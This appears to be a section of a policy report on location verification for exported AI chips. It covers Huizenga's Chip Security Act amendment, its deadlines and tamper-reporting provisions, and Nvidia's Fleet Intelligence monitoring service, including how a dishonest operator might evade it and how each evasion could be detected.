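| Ping-based location verification | A trusted landmark server times the GPU's answers | A copied key |
| Anything else that gives "significant confidence" | Whatever the department approves | Depends on the method |

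"Attestation" here means a company's declaration, not the signed report a GPU produces. The company would have to be headquartered in the United States, be a subsidiary of such a company, or be one the department considers reliable. It would also have to certify that it keeps secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud provider with a data centre in Singapore could probably do this, but the Singapore cloud company would first have to persuade the department that it was reliable.

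A mechanism only has to show that the chip has not gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another country that the department adds. This suits ping-based verification, which can rule out that a chip is in China much more easily than it can confirm that the chip is still in Singapore.

The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. The eight GPUs already in Singapore would not need a mechanism until they changed hands or left the country. The requirement would legally cover chips already smuggled to Shenzhen if someone resold them, but their holders have no reason to comply.

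The department would also gain the power to keep a record of each covered chip, including its location and current user, and to demand this information from anyone involved in designing, selling or exporting the chip. That would provide a legal basis for the registry of paired identities described earlier, although the amendment doesn't require the record to contain cryptographic keys.

### The deadlines

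If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Huizenga's timetable would look like this:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| The final rule and the requirement take effect | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on stronger mechanisms, then again in each of the next three years | Two years | December 2028 |
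| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Two years after an assessment | December 2030, for the first assessment |

Rehman finds these periods far too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter ones. The deadlines are upper limits, so the department could move faster. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 works out to about 233,000 diverted chips a year. At that rate, a one-year delay would let through more than twice as many GPUs as Nvidia's monitoring software now covers.

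The department would still have little time to write a good rule. It would have 60 days between recommending mechanisms and proposing a rule, and about three months after that to gather comments and finish it. It would also have to work out how the rule applies in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

The mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, which favours existing technology. A secure enclosure or a new root of trust would have to come in the later round of stronger mechanisms.

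The department could also waive the requirements, but only if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and its other powers could not deal with competition from unregulated foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before issuing a waiver.

### Reports of tampering

Under the August 2025 amendment, the department "shall require" notification from anyone with an export licence, but in Huizenga's version the final rule "may" include a duty to report. If it does, someone would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. The duty would also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism.

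Whether tampering gets reported depends largely on who has to report it. If the duty falls on the Singapore cloud company, that company may have to report its own tampering. An exporter or chip maker is more likely to report honestly but may never learn of the tampering. Huizenga's bill leaves the choice to the department, which must ask the public for advice on it.

A reporting duty could also produce more reports than BIS can follow up. Suppose the rule covered a million chips, and each year 1% of them failed a check for longer than the repair period. BIS would receive 10,000 reports a year, whereas it now carries out about 1,500 end-use checks across all controlled exports. The duty would also miss some evasion, since a laptop answering checks with a key copied from a chip would not trigger a report.

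### Kill switches

Under Huizenga's text, the section cannot be read as directing the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or anything that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. Under a separate clause, the section also cannot be read as directing the department to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

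Read literally, the kill-switch clause means only that Congress isn't ordering the department to require kill switches. It doesn't forbid the department from requiring them, and a separate clause preserves all of the department's other export-control powers. Supporters often present the clause as a guarantee, but a foreign buyer who wants a firm promise would need a sentence that prohibits kill switches outright.

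### Resistance, evidence and response

Huizenga's amendment sets no level of physical protection and doesn't refer to FIPS 140-3 or any other scale. How much protection it requires depends mostly on how the word "reliable" is interpreted.

| Property | What the amendment demands | What Commerce could add |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance | Nothing specific beyond "reliable verification" and, for pings, "secure" software or firmware | A minimum cost or skill level for extracting a key |
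| Tamper evidence | No seals or logs, though the rule may require reports of any evidence found | Seals, photographs and records for inspectors |
| Tamper response | Nothing | Erasure of the reporting key, which leaves the GPU able to compute |

This makes sense for a rule that has to work on existing chips within a year, but it makes the scheme's security depend on decisions the department has not yet made.

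The most useful provision for tamper protection requires the department, in its assessment after two years, to study methods of preventing tampering, how easily people could defeat them, and how much it would cost to do so "at-scale". That cost is missing from the break-even calculation in the previous section. However, the department could put its findings in a classified annex, and it would report them a year after the first rule took effect.

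### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia is acting before Congress. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data centres. The customer installs an *agent*, a small background program, on each server to collect GPU readings, such as temperature and errors, and send them to Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the service can also obtain signed attestation reports.

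The service uses these server readings and communication delays to check whether a GPU is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Until recently, customers could choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The Singapore company would be one. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that Nvidia staff will continue to visit customer sites after shipment.

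Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate. It also created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. Martin (2026) points out in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the new rules matter most for companies that do business in places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a large deployment for a new tool, but Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. The figure comes mostly from a period when customers could decline, and smugglers would have been among the least likely to sign up, so it shows that the software runs at scale but not that it catches smugglers.

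### If the operator is dishonest

An agent that the customer installs runs on a machine that the customer controls. The Singapore cloud company would have several ways around it:

| What the company does | What Nvidia receives | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Never installs the agent | Nothing | A sales record showing that the company has GPUs |
| Installs it on only some servers | Normal reports from those servers | A count of the GPUs delivered |
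| Alters the agent to invent reports for H100s | Plausible readings | A visit, or inconsistencies in the readings |
| Forwards attestation requests to a Blackwell GPU in Shenzhen | A genuine signature | A strict time limit on the GPU's own answer |
| Copies a Blackwell GPU's key to a laptop in Singapore | A genuine signature, quickly | An inspector who looks for the GPU |

The simplest evasions are the most likely. Suppose the company bought 1,000 eight-GPU servers, sent 50 to Shenzhen and installed the agent on the rest. Nvidia would receive accurate reports from 7,600 GPUs, and would notice the missing 400 only if it knew the company had received 8,000. After several resales, Nvidia often doesn't know how many GPUs a company received. Linking Fleet Intelligence to delivery records would probably catch more smugglers than improving its location estimates.

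The requirement also misses companies that don't rent out GPUs. The shell companies Grunewald describes have no data centre in which to install an agent. Nvidia would have to make every distributor pass the requirement on to the next buyer.

Altered agents are a bigger concern on older chips because, without attestation, a report about an H100 depends on software that the owner can change. On newer GPUs, the signature protects the chip's identity, but how much it helps verify location depends on whether Nvidia times the GPU's own response or only the agent's.

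The tool does give an honest company a cheap way to show BIS that its GPUs are accounted for, and it lets inspectors concentrate on companies that can't or won't do the same. If a customer switches the agent off, Nvidia could delay its next order or send someone to look. But the tool's warnings are of little use if nobody has to respond to them, and Nvidia announced the requirement without a penalty or a starting date.

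Fleet Intelligence could also become the standard way to comply with the new law. The Commerce Department must choose techniques that were feasible on the day the law was enacted, and a tool already running on 100,000 GPUs is an obvious candidate. Before accepting it, the department would need to decide whether Nvidia's servers count as "trusted" landmarks. If the department accepted the tool, Nvidia would be selling the chips and supplying much of the evidence that its customers had not diverted them.

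### Is a mandate feasible?

Supporters of the bill point to the smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, told the hearing with Huang that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". On the right, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation urged House leaders to keep strong chip provisions in the defence bill, because China was exploiting gaps in the current controls.

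The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

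Foster's account is second-hand evidence from someone who wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's actions since then support it. The company requires location checks of its customers, so it can hardly call them infeasible. The bill would also accept audits, which auditors have done for years. A better objection is that location checks are untested, at least against smugglers, because the published tests involved no real attackers.

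In CSET's simulations, pings compared favourably with inspections on cost. Huizenga's amendment would require the Commerce Department to analyse the costs before recommending anything. The department would also have to tell Congress whether it could relax the rules on where chips may go if they have approved mechanisms. This possible benefit to exporters partly answers the fear that tracking will drive foreign customers away, although they would face tracking with no guarantee of looser rules.

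### Would it create new weaknesses?

Any program that answers messages from outside a data centre gives attackers something new to probe. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made a broader version of this argument in August 2025, when he wrote that kill switches and backdoors would be a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The chip let officials recover users' keys, but within about a year the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that users could bypass this feature.

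The comparison is a strong argument against a usage lock, where a stolen master key might stop thousands of GPUs. It is a weaker argument against a ping, because the landmark can confirm only that a device with a certain key answered quickly and has no control over the GPU. Blaze's discovery that the Clipper chip's owners could defeat the control is a separate warning, because this is also the main problem with an exported GPU.

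A location check still adds some risk. A flaw in the firmware that answers pings could give an attacker a way into the GPU, and a flawed agent could expose the server. The government's record of where every chip is and who uses it would be valuable to a spy or a thief. Huizenga's cybersecurity clause addresses part of this concern. He also asks the department to study whether anti-tampering methods would introduce new vulnerabilities, but that study is due two years after enactment, when the first mechanisms could already have been in use for a year. It would be better to have outside researchers test the mechanisms by attacking them before the rule takes effect.

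### China's suspicion of backdoors

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for chips with location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

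The regulator offered no public proof that the H20 contained one. But its worry about future chips isn't absurd, because the Chip Security Act would also apply to covered chips exported lawfully to China. A buyer there can't easily tell firmware that only answers pings from firmware that does more. The bill's supporters reply that it is meant to establish a chip's location and doesn't require a kill switch. A suspicious buyer could still think an American company might secretly add more than the law requires.

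Openness would be a better answer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that the Fleet Intelligence agent would be open source and could only read data from the GPU, so customers could check that claim. They can't check the firmware inside the GPU, which Nvidia keeps closed. Publishing the part that responds to location checks would reassure honest buyers in Singapore as well as in China. It would also help smugglers look for flaws, but an owner with a laboratory would soon break any protection that depends on keeping its code secret.
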